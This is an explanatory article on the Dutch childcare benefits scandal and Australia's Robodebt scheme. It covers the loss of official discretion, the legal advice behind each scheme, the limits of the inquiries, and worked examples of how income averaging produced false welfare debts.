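# Automated enforcement of welfare rules without human discretion: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt

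## The two welfare schemes in outline

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme, governments told very large numbers of people on benefits to repay money, much of which they did not owe. Each scheme applied one rule to everybody and left little room for discretion, which is an official's legal power to choose among outcomes based on the individual case. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in July 2023.

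Writers often cite the two cases together as warnings about automated enforcement, in which software finds, calculates or collects debts by applying fixed rules to data. This description fits Robodebt better than the Dutch scandal, partly because the two countries pay benefits differently.

### How the two countries pay

Dutch parents buy childcare from a centre or a childminding agency, and the state covers part of the price through an allowance. A family qualifies if every parent works, studies or follows a civic integration course. The allowance covers between a third and 96 percent of the hourly rate, depending on the parents' combined income and the number of children. It applies only up to a maximum rate that the government sets each year, and for at most 230 hours a month per child. Parents must pay the rest, known as their personal contribution. The Ministry of Social Affairs and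 Employment is responsible for the policy. The Benefits department of the Ministry of Finance's Tax and Customs Administration ("the benefits office" below) pays and reclaims the allowance.

Parents estimate their income and childcare hours, and the benefits office pays an advance based on those estimates. After the year ends, it settles the final entitlement and reclaims any excess. Reclaims are therefore routine, and a parent who gets a raise in June can owe money the following year without anyone having done anything wrong. The government runs publicity campaigns urging people to report changes early, and nine in ten recipients now know that doing so protects them from having to repay later, according to a parliamentary paper published on Officiële Bekendmakingen. A report to the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer, gives a provisional figure of 720,000 childcare allowances for 2025, worth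 about €5.14 billion. It describes advances and final awards as an automated mass process, with manual work for cases that do not fit.

Australian income support works on a much shorter cycle. Centrelink, the payment service of the Department of Human Services (DHS, now Services Australia), pays by the fortnight. Recipients report their earnings for each fortnight, and those earnings reduce that fortnight's payment. Someone who works for two weeks and then has no work for two weeks receives less for the first period and the full amount for the second, whatever they earn over the year. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for policy and law. The Australian Taxation Office held income figures that covered whole years, which could show that a person had earned more than Centrelink knew about, but not in which fortnight.

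### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare allowance dates from the Childcare Act of 2004 and a 2005 general act on means-tested benefits. Some childminding agencies soon began to claim it for their clients without collecting the personal contribution. Investigators raided one of them, De Appelbloesem, in 2009, and a court sentenced its director to eighteen months in prison, but the benefits office still reclaimed the allowance from the parents. Political pressure rose sharply in 2013, when the broadcaster RTL Nieuws revealed that a gang had helped Bulgarian migrants collect health care and housing allowances and leave the country. That fraud involved some 800 people and about €4 million over six years. Parliament wanted stricter checks, and the tax authority formed a team to find agencies that made fraud possible. In its eleventh case, the team investigated an agency in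 Eindhoven and found no evidence of fraud. In April 2014 the authorities nevertheless classified 317 of the agency's clients as fraudsters, almost all of them people with dual citizenship. Thousands of other parents lost their allowance under the all-or-nothing rule, the practice of setting a year's allowance at zero when parents could not prove some part of the required costs or documents, for which a missing signature could be enough.

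The Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the Eindhoven parents in August 2017, and the press took up the story a year later. In October 2019 the Council of State, whose judicial division is the highest court for benefit disputes, ended the all-or-nothing rule by reversing its own earlier rulings. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, the House of Representatives of the States General's *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), concluded that lawmakers, administrators and judges had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Redress is still under way, and its budget is heading towards €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported in October that the government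 is unlikely to meet its own deadline of late 2027.

It remains uncertain how many families the Dutch scandal harmed. An older, often repeated estimate is 26,000 parents. The official count, based on applications for redress, is far higher. By 31 December 2025, 69,577 people had applied, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). The ministry had recognised 43,753 of them as harmed and made 43,301 payments of at least €30,000. The government told the Eerste Kamer (2026) that compensation under the main arrangements had reached just over €1.7 billion by the same date.

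In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the recognised parents were not victims. It relied on internal emails and memos and on seven people close to the assessments. If the report is right, the true number of victims among those recognised by the end of 2025 is below 24,000. The ministry did not expressly deny the finding. It replied that nobody could draw a sound conclusion without reassessing every file (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026).

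The official count may also miss people. About 14,740 of the recognised parents had failed a quick first check and were recognised only after staff spent more time on their files, and the Ministerie van Financiën still had roughly 2,200 open objections about whether a parent was harmed. The figure of 43,753 is best read as the number of people the ministry has agreed to treat as victims. It also leaves out their children. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, three members of parliament, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), have asked the government to respond to a court ruling, published on 25 November 2026, that holds the State liable for harm to the children of one affected parent.

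### Robodebt

Australia had compared welfare records with tax records for years before Robodebt. From 2004, a matching system found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year. Because each investigation took time and money, staff investigated only the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. The 2015 federal budget promised to pursue many more, with projected savings of A$1.5 billion. After pilots in 2015, DHS launched the Online Compliance Intervention in July 2016, which the press called Robodebt. The system prompted people to explain discrepancies online. If they did not supply their earnings for each fortnight, it used income averaging, which divided the annual figure evenly over fortnights and treated the result as what the person had earned in each. The government expected the system to be able to send 20,000 notices a week, about as many as staff had previously investigated in a year. DHS renamed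 and adjusted the programme in February 2017 and again in September 2018, but kept income averaging both times.

Court challenges brought the Australian scheme to an end. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government consented to Federal Court orders that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In May 2020 it scrapped the scheme and promised to refund 470,000 debts. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a A$1.872 billion settlement of a class action, and the judge, Bernard Murphy, called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". In October 2022 a new government dropped the cases of another 197,000 people that were still under review, and parliament's lower house apologised in August 2023.

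The 470,000 figure counts debts, and one person could have several, while the settlement covered about 400,000 people. The settlement's headline value is much larger than the A$751 million in repayments because much of the rest was debt that the government stopped pursuing. The scheme failed as a savings measure. By September 2019 it had cost A$606 million and recouped A$785 million, and the later refunds alone came to almost as much as it had recouped. Whether the scheme contributed to deaths is disputed. Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* links it to a number of suicides, and several families have blamed it for the death of a relative. Kathryn Campbell, a former head of DHS, denied any such link before a Senate committee in July 2020.

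### Three ways discretion disappears

Welfare officials may have no discretion because the law allows none. The Dutch benefits law had no hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from a rule when applying it would have extreme effects. A committee of the Dutch House of Representatives blamed the cabinet and parliament for this, finding that they had passed highly inflexible legislation and paid far too little attention to proportionality, the principle that the harm a decision does to a person must not be excessive for its purpose.

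Automation can also leave staff no occasion to use the discretion they have in law. Under Australia's older matching system, an employee looked at a discrepancy and decided whether the person really had a debt. Robodebt removed most of that work. If the recipient supplied no information, the system could raise a debt from a tax record without any DHS employee checking whether the annual figure was evidence of what the person had earned in a particular fortnight.

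Staff may also have discretion but believe that they do not. The Dutch benefits office maintained for years that the law obliged it to reclaim everything, and the courts agreed. In October 2019 the Council of State changed course and held that the office could weigh proportionality case by case, though the wording of the law was not the reason for the change. The 2020 committee went further and wrote that the administrative courts had helped to keep up a ruthless application of the rules "over and above what was prescribed by law". The missing hardship clause therefore explains only part of the Dutch harm, and a good deal of the rest is explained by a settled belief about what the law required.

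How to repair such a system depends on which of these problems it has. A hardship clause does nothing for a case that no official ever opens, and a new screen in the software does little for staff who think the law gives them no discretion.

By the same distinction, the two scandals are less alike than their reputation suggests. Robodebt automated the calculation of debts. The Dutch office used computers for its bulk payments, but people did much of the work that ruined families. Officials visited sixteen childminders in the Eindhoven case, chose to treat an agency's clients as a group, and handled objections one file at a time. They often had a family's file in front of them and still applied the all-or-nothing rule. These parents lacked human review in the full sense, which is examination of a case by a person who has the information and the power to change the result.

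The loss of discretion does not fully explain Robodebt either, for a different reason. Averaging had no lawful basis, as the attorney-general, Christian Porter, conceded in May 2020. A caseworker with wide discretion could have waived such a debt but could not have made it valid, because it lacked evidence of earnings in each fortnight.

### What the inquiries could examine

Most public knowledge of the two schemes comes from official inquiries, each with a limited remit. The House gave the 2020 Dutch committee less than six months to establish what ministers and the most senior officials knew and did between 2013 and November 2019. Its remit excluded lower-ranking officials, as well as blacklists and risk profiles that used nationality. The Dutch data protection authority investigated the use of nationality separately. The committee's report therefore covers decisions at the top well but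 explains little about how the tax authority's systems selected families. A second parliamentary committee, whose report "Blind to people and the law" appeared in February 2024, had a wider remit that covered fraud policy across the benefits system, including the role of parliament and the courts.

The two Ombudsmen had the weakest powers, since they could recommend changes but not order them. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman also depended on the departments to answer honestly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later proposed a legal duty on departments and their staff to assist the Ombudsman, and a stronger power for the Ombudsman to obtain information.

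The Royal Commission could not punish anyone. It made 57 recommendations and, in a sealed chapter that is now public, referred individuals to other bodies. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), including Campbell and the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had been social services minister in 2015. The NACC first declined to investigate, then reversed its decision in 2025 after its inspector had found a perceived conflict of interest. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that Mark Withnell of DHS had intentionally misled DSS officers who were preparing the cabinet submission in 2015, and that Serena Wilson of DSS had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the act defines it, which is a narrower question than whether they did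 their jobs properly. The NACC referred nobody to prosecutors because key admissions were inadmissible in criminal proceedings. It also heard its witnesses in private, which Kate Chaney MP's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) criticised.

| Inquiry | Reported | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Ombudsman (Australia) | April 2017 | Investigate on its own initiative; recommend changes | Could not order changes; depended on the departments' candour |
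| National Ombudsman (Netherlands) | August 2017 | Investigate the authorities' conduct; recommend compensation | Covered 232 parents from one case; could not order payment |
| Committee of the House of Representatives of the States General | December 2020 | Question ministers and senior officials under oath | No risk profiles, blacklists or lower-ranking officials; nothing on compensation after November 2019 |
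| Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme | July 2023 | Compel evidence; refer people to other bodies | Could not convict or discipline anyone |
| Second Dutch parliamentary committee | February 2024 | Question witnesses under oath about fraud policy across the benefits system | Could not punish anyone or award compensation |
| National Anti-Corruption Commission | March 2026 | Demand documents; examine witnesses; make findings of corrupt conduct | Six people and specific events of 2015, 2017 and 2018; no public hearings |

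## Establishing what the law permits before automating it

An agency has to establish how much the law lets it reclaim before it uses software to calculate debts. Dutch and Australian officials both had written legal advice on that question years before the harm became public. The advice was cautious in both countries, but much of that caution had been lost by the time of the final decision.

### The hardship clause that the Dutch cabinet dropped

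In 2004 the Dutch government was drafting the general act on means-tested benefits, which would put one benefits office in charge of several allowances. An early draft contained a hardship clause. In April the Council for the Judiciary (Raad voor de rechtspraak), which advises on bills that affect the courts, commented on the clause in *Wetsvoorstel Algemene wet inkomensafhankelijke regelingen* (2004). It said the clause could cause disputes and bring many cases to court, because people would be able to appeal against decisions made under it. The number of cases would depend on how officials used the clause, and the council did not estimate it.

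The hardship clause was gone from the bill by the summer, and in July the Council of State, which advises on bills as well as judging disputes, objected. It wrote that mass processes such as paying rent, childcare and healthcare allowances needed a hardship clause if the government wanted to prevent serious unfairness. It repeated the point when it reviewed an accompanying bill, and asked the cabinet to at least keep the hardship clauses already in the separate laws. Keeping those clauses would not have helped parents who received childcare allowance, because the Childcare Act had none.

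In its reply of 20 September, published in Raad van State (2004), the cabinet gave three reasons for refusing to add a hardship clause to the bill. First, the bill was meant to make concepts and administration uniform, which in principle left no room for exceptions. Second, tax law, from which the bill borrowed its definition of income, already had a hardship clause, and any relief under it would carry over to the allowances automatically. Third, the cabinet shared the Council for the Judiciary's worry about litigation.

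The argument from tax law did not cover the kind of case in which the all-or-nothing rule later harmed parents. Relief under tax law could correct a family's income figure, but it did not help parents whose income figure was correct and who could not prove part of their childcare costs.

Accounts of the scandal often repeat that the cabinet wanted the benefits office to run like a machine. The phrase comes from the 2020 committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, which was paraphrasing the cabinet's argument that, with so many allowances to pay, exceptions would disrupt the work. The cabinet's own reply to the Council of State is less vivid but makes a similar argument on a related point. The Council doubted that it was always fair for the bill to treat a year's income as if it had arrived evenly over the year. The cabinet answered that exceptions would be a heavy administrative burden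 and that a system based on annual incomes had to tolerate some roughness.

Robodebt's income averaging was based on much the same assumption. Dutch officials could lawfully rely on it because lawmakers had discussed it openly and written it into the act, which nobody had done in Australia.

Members of the Dutch House drafted an amendment to add a general hardship clause, but the House never voted on it. Sixteen years later, in May 2020, the government asked for advice on a bill to widen the act's hardship provisions, partly for past cases. The Council of State's advice (Raad van State, 2020) is dated eight days after the request.

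### The State Advocate's advice of 2009

Without a hardship clause, much depended on how officials read the rest of the law. The Childcare Act tied the allowance to the parents' means and the cost of care. It did not provide that parents who failed to meet one condition lost the whole allowance. Section 26 of the general act was stricter and required full repayment of any amount the office should not have paid, as the law professor Marseille explained to the 2020 committee.

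The office applies the first provision to set the year's entitlement, then the second to reclaim any overpayment. A family owes a tenth of what it was paid if the office sets the entitlement at 90 percent of that amount, but section 26 makes it repay the entire year if the entitlement is set at zero. Most of the rule's severity therefore came from the first step, where the law was less strict.

The benefits office faced this choice in the case of De Appelbloesem, a childminding agency that investigators raided in 2009. About 2,000 parents had contracts with the agency, and many paid no personal contribution. In December an employee asked the State Advocate, the lawyer in private practice who acts for the Dutch state, whether such parents had any right to the allowance. The employee argued in a memo that the allowance is by definition a contribution towards a parent's costs, so a parent without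 costs cannot receive it. A draft reply followed three days later.

The State Advocate's draft *Advies herziening toeslag kinderopvang* (2009) tests the memo's argument by following it step by step. Suppose care costs €1,000 on paper and the state covers 80 percent, so the allowance is €800 and the parent should pay €200. If the parent pays nothing, the care really costs only €800, so the correct allowance is 80 percent of that, or €640, and the parent's share is €160. If the parent doesn't pay this share either, the allowance falls to €512. Each round multiplies the allowance by 0.8, and after sixteen cuts it is below €24, the minimum the office pays out.

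The State Advocate accepted this logic but saw that the allowance falls to zero only if the parent pays none of the lower contributions either. Childminders normally want some payment. The first cut was therefore easy to justify, but cutting the allowance to zero called for caution and an assessment of each case. In the example, a parent who pays the €160 keeps an allowance of €640 and repays €160, but would repay €800 under the all-or-nothing rule.

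The draft did give the office some support. The State Advocate called it "pleitbaar", or arguable, to set the allowance at zero provisionally, as long as parents could then show that they did bear costs. The State Advocate reasoned that these parents had filed an incorrect application and could be expected to clear it up, and even raised the possibility of fines and prosecution for forgery. The 2020 committee wrote in its short summary that the State Advocate viewed the strict approach as arguable, but left out the condition that parents could still correct the zero, which its longer account includes.

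### How the condition disappeared

The government later searched its archives to find out what had happened to the draft. Its reconstruction, *Toelichting landsadvocaat 2009*, shows that staff knew what depended on the State Advocate's view. According to a memo for a meeting on 12 January 2010, if the State Advocate disagreed with setting allowances at zero, staff would have to assess every affected file and lower either the hours or the hourly price. If the State Advocate agreed, the office could deal with this kind of fraud without even sending parents a letter with questions, which also made the strict reading much less work to administer.

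By March the office's legal specialists held that parents without costs had no right to an allowance. An internal evaluation in September cited the State Advocate in support of full repayment but left out the individual assessment. In an October note, officials acknowledged that the law was contested where parents paid their contribution afterwards. They wanted the courts to decide, because this would set visible limits and produce case law. A December memo rated the office's chances in court as high where parents had paid nothing and much lower where they had paid late. With management's agreement, the office kept to the strict position in both situations.

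Investigators had meanwhile found none of the suspicious patterns they were looking for in the claims of 650 parents, about a third of the agency's total. Those parents received their withheld payment for December 2009 ten months late, which is a strong argument for looking at files individually.

The draft never became final advice. It reappeared in 2011 as an appendix to advice about backdated claims, but does not appear in later files on De Appelbloesem and similar cases. It is also unclear who chose the strict reading. The reconstruction refers to a decision taken with one member of the management team, but the search found no separate record of it. In a letter to parliament (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2020), Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for finance, conceded that the office had not fully followed the advice, particularly on partial awards. She still declined to publish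 it, citing lawyer-client confidentiality.

Experts disagree about how much freedom the office had. Marseille was convinced that the courts would have accepted a proportionate approach. Another professor, Zijlstra, who studied the case law for the 2020 committee, thought this conceivable but not probable. The doubt is mostly about the years after the Council of State ruled in the office's favour. The office did not yet have those rulings when it made its choice in early 2010, and its own lawyer had described a milder option. Later it also applied the rule to administrative errors, which the 2009 advice did not cover.

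### A warning that vanished before the Australian cabinet met

In Australia the legal problem was more basic. DSS had legal advice from 2014 that using income averaging to work out entitlements might not be consistent with social security legislation, and it held that the law would have to change first. DHS, which was developing the proposal, wanted to go ahead. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's full investigation report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), sets out what happened next.

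On 12 February 2015 DHS asked Scott Morrison, then social services minister, for permission to develop the PAYG Clean Up, named after the "pay as you go" tax records it would use. The Royal Commission later found the request fairly frank. DHS told the minister that averaging conflicted with social security policy, required new legislation and was likely to misstate what people had earned in a fortnight. It also linked averaging to the size of the programme, which was to carry out 866,857 checks and save about A$1 billion. Morrison agreed on 20 February and accepted a recommendation that the two departments prepare policy and legislative changes.

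Less than five weeks later, on 25 March, the cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the measure, one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. The proposal put to the ministers did not mention averaging or the legal obstacle.

While the departments were redrafting the proposal, Mark Withnell, the DHS manager responsible for payment integrity, told two DSS officials, Kimber and McBride, that the scheme would not involve averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that he knew averaging would be central to the scheme and meant to mislead them. Withnell told its investigators that he had written the amendments that made the proposal appear free of averaging.

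According to the computing magazine Information Age, he argued that the law did not need to change because staff would mostly assess cases by hand and would average incomes only as a last resort, as DHS had done for decades.

The numbers were inconsistent with this account. DHS had the staff for fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year, and the proposal promised about 867,000 checks over three years, or 289,000 a year, nearly ten times what staff could have handled. The NACC found that Withnell understood this. A reviewer at DSS or in the finance ministry who had both figures could have worked out, without knowing any social security law, that staff would not be deciding most cases.

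The finding against Withnell is narrower than some headlines suggested. The NACC was not satisfied that he meant to mislead the cabinet committee, because two colleagues may have persuaded him by 26 February that no legislation was necessary. It also accepted that the circumstances might make him less morally culpable. Information Age quotes the NACC as criticising DHS for "profound ignorance of social security law and legislation", for leaving its own lawyers out of the design work and for an unrealistic timetable. So one official deceived another department, but his own organisation also had no reliable way of checking whether he was right about the law.

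### Why the NACC cleared Morrison

In its sealed chapter, the Royal Commission found that the minister, Morrison, understood that the measure relied on averaging, had been warned that this was contrary to the legislation, and did nothing to ensure that the departments prepared the legislative changes. It also rejected as untrue his evidence that he had been told averaging was an established DHS practice. It did not decide whether he knew the cabinet paper was misleading or had dishonestly avoided an obvious question.

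The NACC's deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, did not accept that Morrison should have noticed that the paper was misleading. He had relied, as ministers are expected to, on his department's advice, the proposal itself and the finance ministry's briefing. She blamed DHS and especially DSS for not telling ministers that the law had to change. Kilgour had also heard new evidence that compliance officers had long used averaging as a last resort after a thorough examination, which supports part of what Morrison had told the Royal Commission. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, quotes her conclusion at length and presents it as vindication.

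In February DHS told Morrison in writing that the scheme needed legislation, and in March he took a proposal to cabinet that included none. He may well have honestly assumed that officials had solved the problem in between. But if he had asked what had happened to the legislative package, he would probably have uncovered the whole difficulty.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that every new cabinet proposal state whether the government would need to change the law, beyond authorising the spending, to carry it out lawfully. Departments should attach any legal advice on this and say whether the Australian Government Solicitor agrees with it. According to the NACC, the government has since implemented the recommendations on the budget process. The Royal Commission also proposed that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not,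 a rule that would also have applied to the Dutch draft of 2009.

### Two different faults, and why software hides both

The Dutch office chose the harshest defensible reading of a strict law, while the Australian government used a method that the law did not allow. A reviewer needs to ask different questions to find each fault.

Asking whether the scheme was lawful would probably have been enough in Australia. The NACC thought it very likely that, with competent independent legal advice, the government would not have approved the programme without new legislation, if at all. The same question would have achieved little in the Netherlands, because a careful lawyer could have answered that the strict reading of the law was arguable, and the highest court agreed for years. A reviewer there also needed to ask whether the law permitted a milder reading and who had decided against it.

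Both kinds of choice are hard to notice once they are in software. If a program sets an allowance at zero because a contribution is missing, the result looks the same whether parliament required it or a manager preferred it. If a program divides a year's income by 26, the fortnightly amount appears in the same format as one copied from a payslip, so nobody looking at the screen can tell that it is an estimate. The recipient gets a letter with a sum to pay. Many identical results may even reassure an auditor, since consistent treatment is usually a sign that an agency is following the rules.

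The qualifications that lawyers attach to their advice, such as "for the time being" and "depending on the circumstances", are also hard to automate. They have no obvious place in a calculation that must return an amount, unless the designer adds a step where the process stops and a person looks at the case. Qualifications can also be lost without software, as happened when Dutch officials dropped them over a few months of memos. But an auditor can compare a memo with the advice it summarises. Program code usually contains no trace of the legal opinion behind it, so an auditor needs a separate record of which provision each rule relies on, which other readings the lawyers considered open, and who made the choice.

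### Income apportionment

An agency can also get the law wrong for decades without anyone hiding anything. Income apportionment, a separate Australian method much older than Robodebt, spread the earnings on a payslip over the Centrelink fortnights that the pay period overlapped. This was a much smaller approximation than averaging a whole year's income, and it started from real evidence of when a person worked, but the legislation did not authorise it.

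*Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025), from the Australian government's Office of Impact Analysis, describes income apportionment as generally unlawful. The practice dates from the early 1990s and ended in December 2020, when a change in the law simplified the assessment of earnings. Around 5.5 million debts, held by about 3 million people, are potentially affected. That is almost twelve times the number of debts that the government promised to refund under Robodebt, but the average debt is only A$800. The debts are worth A$4.4 billion, which is their full value rather than the amount by which they were wrong.

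The government gave back the money it had collected through Robodebt, but for apportionment it changed the law retrospectively. The Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025* (2025), which became law on 4 December 2025, validated the method for entitlement periods between 1 July 1991 and 6 December 2020. The Department of Social Services explains in its policy guide that the validation also covers debts resulting from the method. A person can therefore no longer escape such a debt merely by showing that the method had no legal basis at the time.

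The act also provided some relief. It created a resolution scheme to pay people affected by apportionment, widened the special circumstances in which officials may waive a debt, and set a standard threshold of A$250, indexed to inflation, for waiving small debts. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 45, 2025-26* places the act in a series of laws that respond to unlawful decisions by government agencies, and notes that in most of these cases the agencies had not known they were breaking the law.

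## Calculating the debt

The arithmetic in both schemes is simple enough to check by hand. Robodebt's income averaging started from false facts. The Dutch benefits office often knew the facts to the cent, and the harm came from the all-or-nothing rule its officials used to turn those facts into a debt.

### How averaging creates a false debt

In Australia, an overpayment debt is the difference between what Centrelink paid a person for a period and what the person was legally entitled to, according to the High Court's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026).

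In an invented example, a café worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the financial year, then earns nothing and receives A$500 of benefit each fortnight for the second half. Under a simplified taper, people can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, then lose 50 cents of benefit for each extra dollar. The worker has no income while on benefit, so every payment is correct and the true debt is zero.

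Averaging divides the year's A$26,000 by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. That is A$900 above the free amount, so it reduces the benefit by A$450. By this calculation, Centrelink should have paid A$50 a fortnight instead of A$500. Over the 13 fortnights on benefit, the false debt is 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, out of A$6,500 paid.

The result is too high even if the worker had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. In that case, the worker could also have claimed A$50 in each of the other 13 fortnights, or A$650 in total. Robodebt applied the average only to fortnights in which the worker was recorded as receiving a benefit, so it counted the supposed overpayments and left out the matching underpayments.

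The real taper was steeper. In 2016 an unemployed adult on Newstart, then the main unemployment payment, could earn A$104 a fortnight before the payment was reduced. It fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned between A$104 and A$254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. At those rates an income of A$1,000 reduces the benefit by A$522.60, more than the A$500 payment in the example, so the worker would owe the whole A$6,500. The rules also included Working Credit for unemployed people and an Income Bank for students, which let people with irregular work keep more of their benefit.

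### How the system replaced reported income

Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), which rely on facts agreed with the government, describe the version of Robodebt that began in February 2017. DHS first compared a person's income in the tax records with the income they had reported to Centrelink. If the person had received benefits for only a quarter of the year, it compared their reports with a quarter of their annual income.

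This first comparison already assumed steady earnings. For the café worker, comparing half of A$26,000 with the zero income reported while on benefit would produce a discrepancy of A$13,000. Averaging therefore affected who came under suspicion as well as the size of their calculated debts.

To calculate the debt, the system divided the income by the number of days in the period of employment and multiplied by 14 to get a fortnightly average. If the café's record ended when the work did, the system would apply that average to the right months and there would be no false debt. But if a single record covered the whole year, for example because the worker stayed on the books or did an occasional shift, the system would also spread the earnings over the months on benefit.

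DHS told its compliance officers to use "suitable information". Their instructions excluded the fortnightly reports the person had made at the time unless someone had verified them, but allowed the averaged tax figure, which nobody had checked against any fortnight either. Unless the person supplied something better, the averaged figure replaced their reports, even though the reports were stronger evidence.

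### Deanna Amato's A$1.48

Deanna Amato worked for a café and received Austudy, a payment for students, for five fortnights between April and June 2012. She reported her income each fortnight, and Centrelink paid her A$2,882.20 in total. She later told the Royal Commission that she had worked full-time for the first six months of the financial year and then cut back on work to study. Her tax record covered the whole financial year, and the system spread her earnings evenly across the year.

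| Calculation | Alleged overpayment | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018, from averaged income | A$2,924.28 | A$291.10 | A$3,215.38 |
| March 2019, after an internal check | A$2,504.42 | A$250.40 | A$2,754.82 |
| August 2019, from employer and bank records | A$1.48 | none | waived |

The first alleged overpayment was more than Centrelink had paid her in total. The system had included a fortnight in late March for which she had received no Austudy, which added about A$420 to the alleged debt. An officer noticed this in 2019 and removed the fortnight but still averaged her income.

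Amato had been entitled to a payment for that fortnight. When DHS checked her actual earnings, it found that it had underpaid her by A$482.83 for that fortnight and by A$3.81 elsewhere, and had overpaid her by A$1.48. Overall, the government owed her A$485.16. According to Victoria Legal Aid, the department told her only about the A$1.48 overpayment.

The penalty for failing to provide information was roughly 10 percent of the debt, so the error in the averaging increased the penalty too.

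### When averaging works and when it misses real debts

Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It can also give the right total for someone whose income varies, as long as they are on benefit throughout and their income stays within one part of the taper. Under the simplified taper, a person who earns A$300 in one fortnight and A$500 in the next should lose A$100 and then A$200 of benefit, or A$300 in total. Using the average income of A$400 reduces the benefit by A$150 each fortnight, which gives the same total.

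Averaging produces errors when income crosses one of the points where the taper changes. A benefit of A$500 runs out at an income of A$1,100, and anything earned beyond that cannot reduce it further. Averaging moves this surplus into fortnights where it does reduce the benefit, which creates false debts. At the lower end, averaging can hide real debts. Suppose someone on benefit all year conceals earnings of A$200 in every second fortnight. The true overpayment is 13 × A$50, or A$650, but the average income is A$100, which is within the free amount, so averaging finds no debt.

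Averaging can also favour people who hid large sums. Someone who secretly earned A$1,000 a fortnight during 13 fortnights on benefit, then neither worked nor claimed for the rest of the year, owes A$5,850. Averaging spreads that income over the year at A$500 a fortnight and reduces the debt to A$2,600, less than half of what it would charge the café worker, who did nothing wrong.

How often averaging fails therefore depends on how steady people's earnings are. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed government data on this for the Royal Commission and summarised his results on Austaxpolicy. Among benefit recipients with earnings, fewer than 3 percent of those on youth payments had a stable income over a financial year, compared with around 5 percent on Newstart and Austudy and between 5 and 10 percent on parenting payments. Of those whose income varied, more than 80 percent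 had periods when it differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight.

People also often moved on and off benefits. In 2015–16 about 500,000 people joined Newstart and 325,000 left it. Many of those who left had presumably found work, like the café worker. Averaging was therefore least reliable for people who found work, as the benefit system encouraged them to do.

### Calculating from payslips

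Calculating a debt from payslips still involves approximations, but much smaller ones. Matthew Chaplin, the appellant in the High Court of Australia case, had a casual job at a grocery store while receiving youth allowance in 2014 and 2015. His pay weeks ran from Monday to Sunday, but his benefit periods began on a Thursday. One payslip, for A$473.55, covered a week split between two benefit periods and did not show which days he had worked.

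Chaplin had mistakenly reported his take-home pay instead of his pay before tax, and for the wrong two weeks. DHS learned from tax data that his income was higher than he had said, and in October 2019 it demanded A$911.98. A tribunal later used his payslips to calculate a debt of A$806.16, out of the A$2,804.02 he had received. Tax data can therefore indicate a genuine debt, even if they cannot establish its size.

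Chaplin argued that income should not count at all if nobody could tell in which fortnight he had earned it. The court disagreed in June 2026, holding that for periods before the law changed in December 2020, such income counts in the fortnight the person received it. The tribunal had instead treated each week's pay as earned on the Sunday, and had calculated the same debt.

An auditor can test a debt by calculating it with two reasonable ways of assigning income to fortnights. If both give the same debt, the uncertainty about dates hardly matters. In Amato's case, switching from averaging to real records reduced the debt from A$2,504.42 to A$1.48, so averaging had produced almost all of it.

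### How often Robodebt was wrong

Robodebt has no single error rate because the available figures count different things. The figure quoted most often in early 2017, 20 percent, was the share of people receiving a first letter about a discrepancy who then explained it, so that no debt followed. This is best read as a minimum, because it leaves out people who never saw the letter or could not find old payslips, as well as debts that were real but too high.

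By a legal standard, the error rate for debts based on averaging was 100 percent. The government reduced to zero every debt it had calculated wholly or partly from averaged income. Some of these people had probably been overpaid because they under-reported their earnings, as Chaplin did, but the government cancelled their debts along with the rest.

Whiteford's figures measure how often the assumption behind averaging was false. This was the case for at least nine in ten recipients with earnings. Not all of their debts were wrong by a large amount, because some variation cancels out. His figures also cover benefit recipients in general, whereas Robodebt pursued people with a discrepancy in their records.

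Individual recalculations show how large an error could be but not how common errors were. Victoria Legal Aid (2019) reported that the government had wiped the debts of both clients in its test cases, Amato and Madeleine Masterton. Lawyers choose strong cases as test cases, so these two outcomes are weak evidence about the other debts.

Recalculating a random sample of the debts from payslips would give the most useful figures, showing how many people owed nothing, how many owed less than the scheme calculated and how many owed more. The government could have commissioned such a sample during the 2015 pilots, at little cost compared with the savings it expected. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, did not produce accurate results, but this finding does not show what percentage of the debts were wrong.

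Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) point out in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* that the algorithm was simple compared with modern machine-learning systems, and that its harms were therefore entirely predictable. The example of the café worker supports this, because anyone who knew the taper could have found the problem with basic arithmetic.

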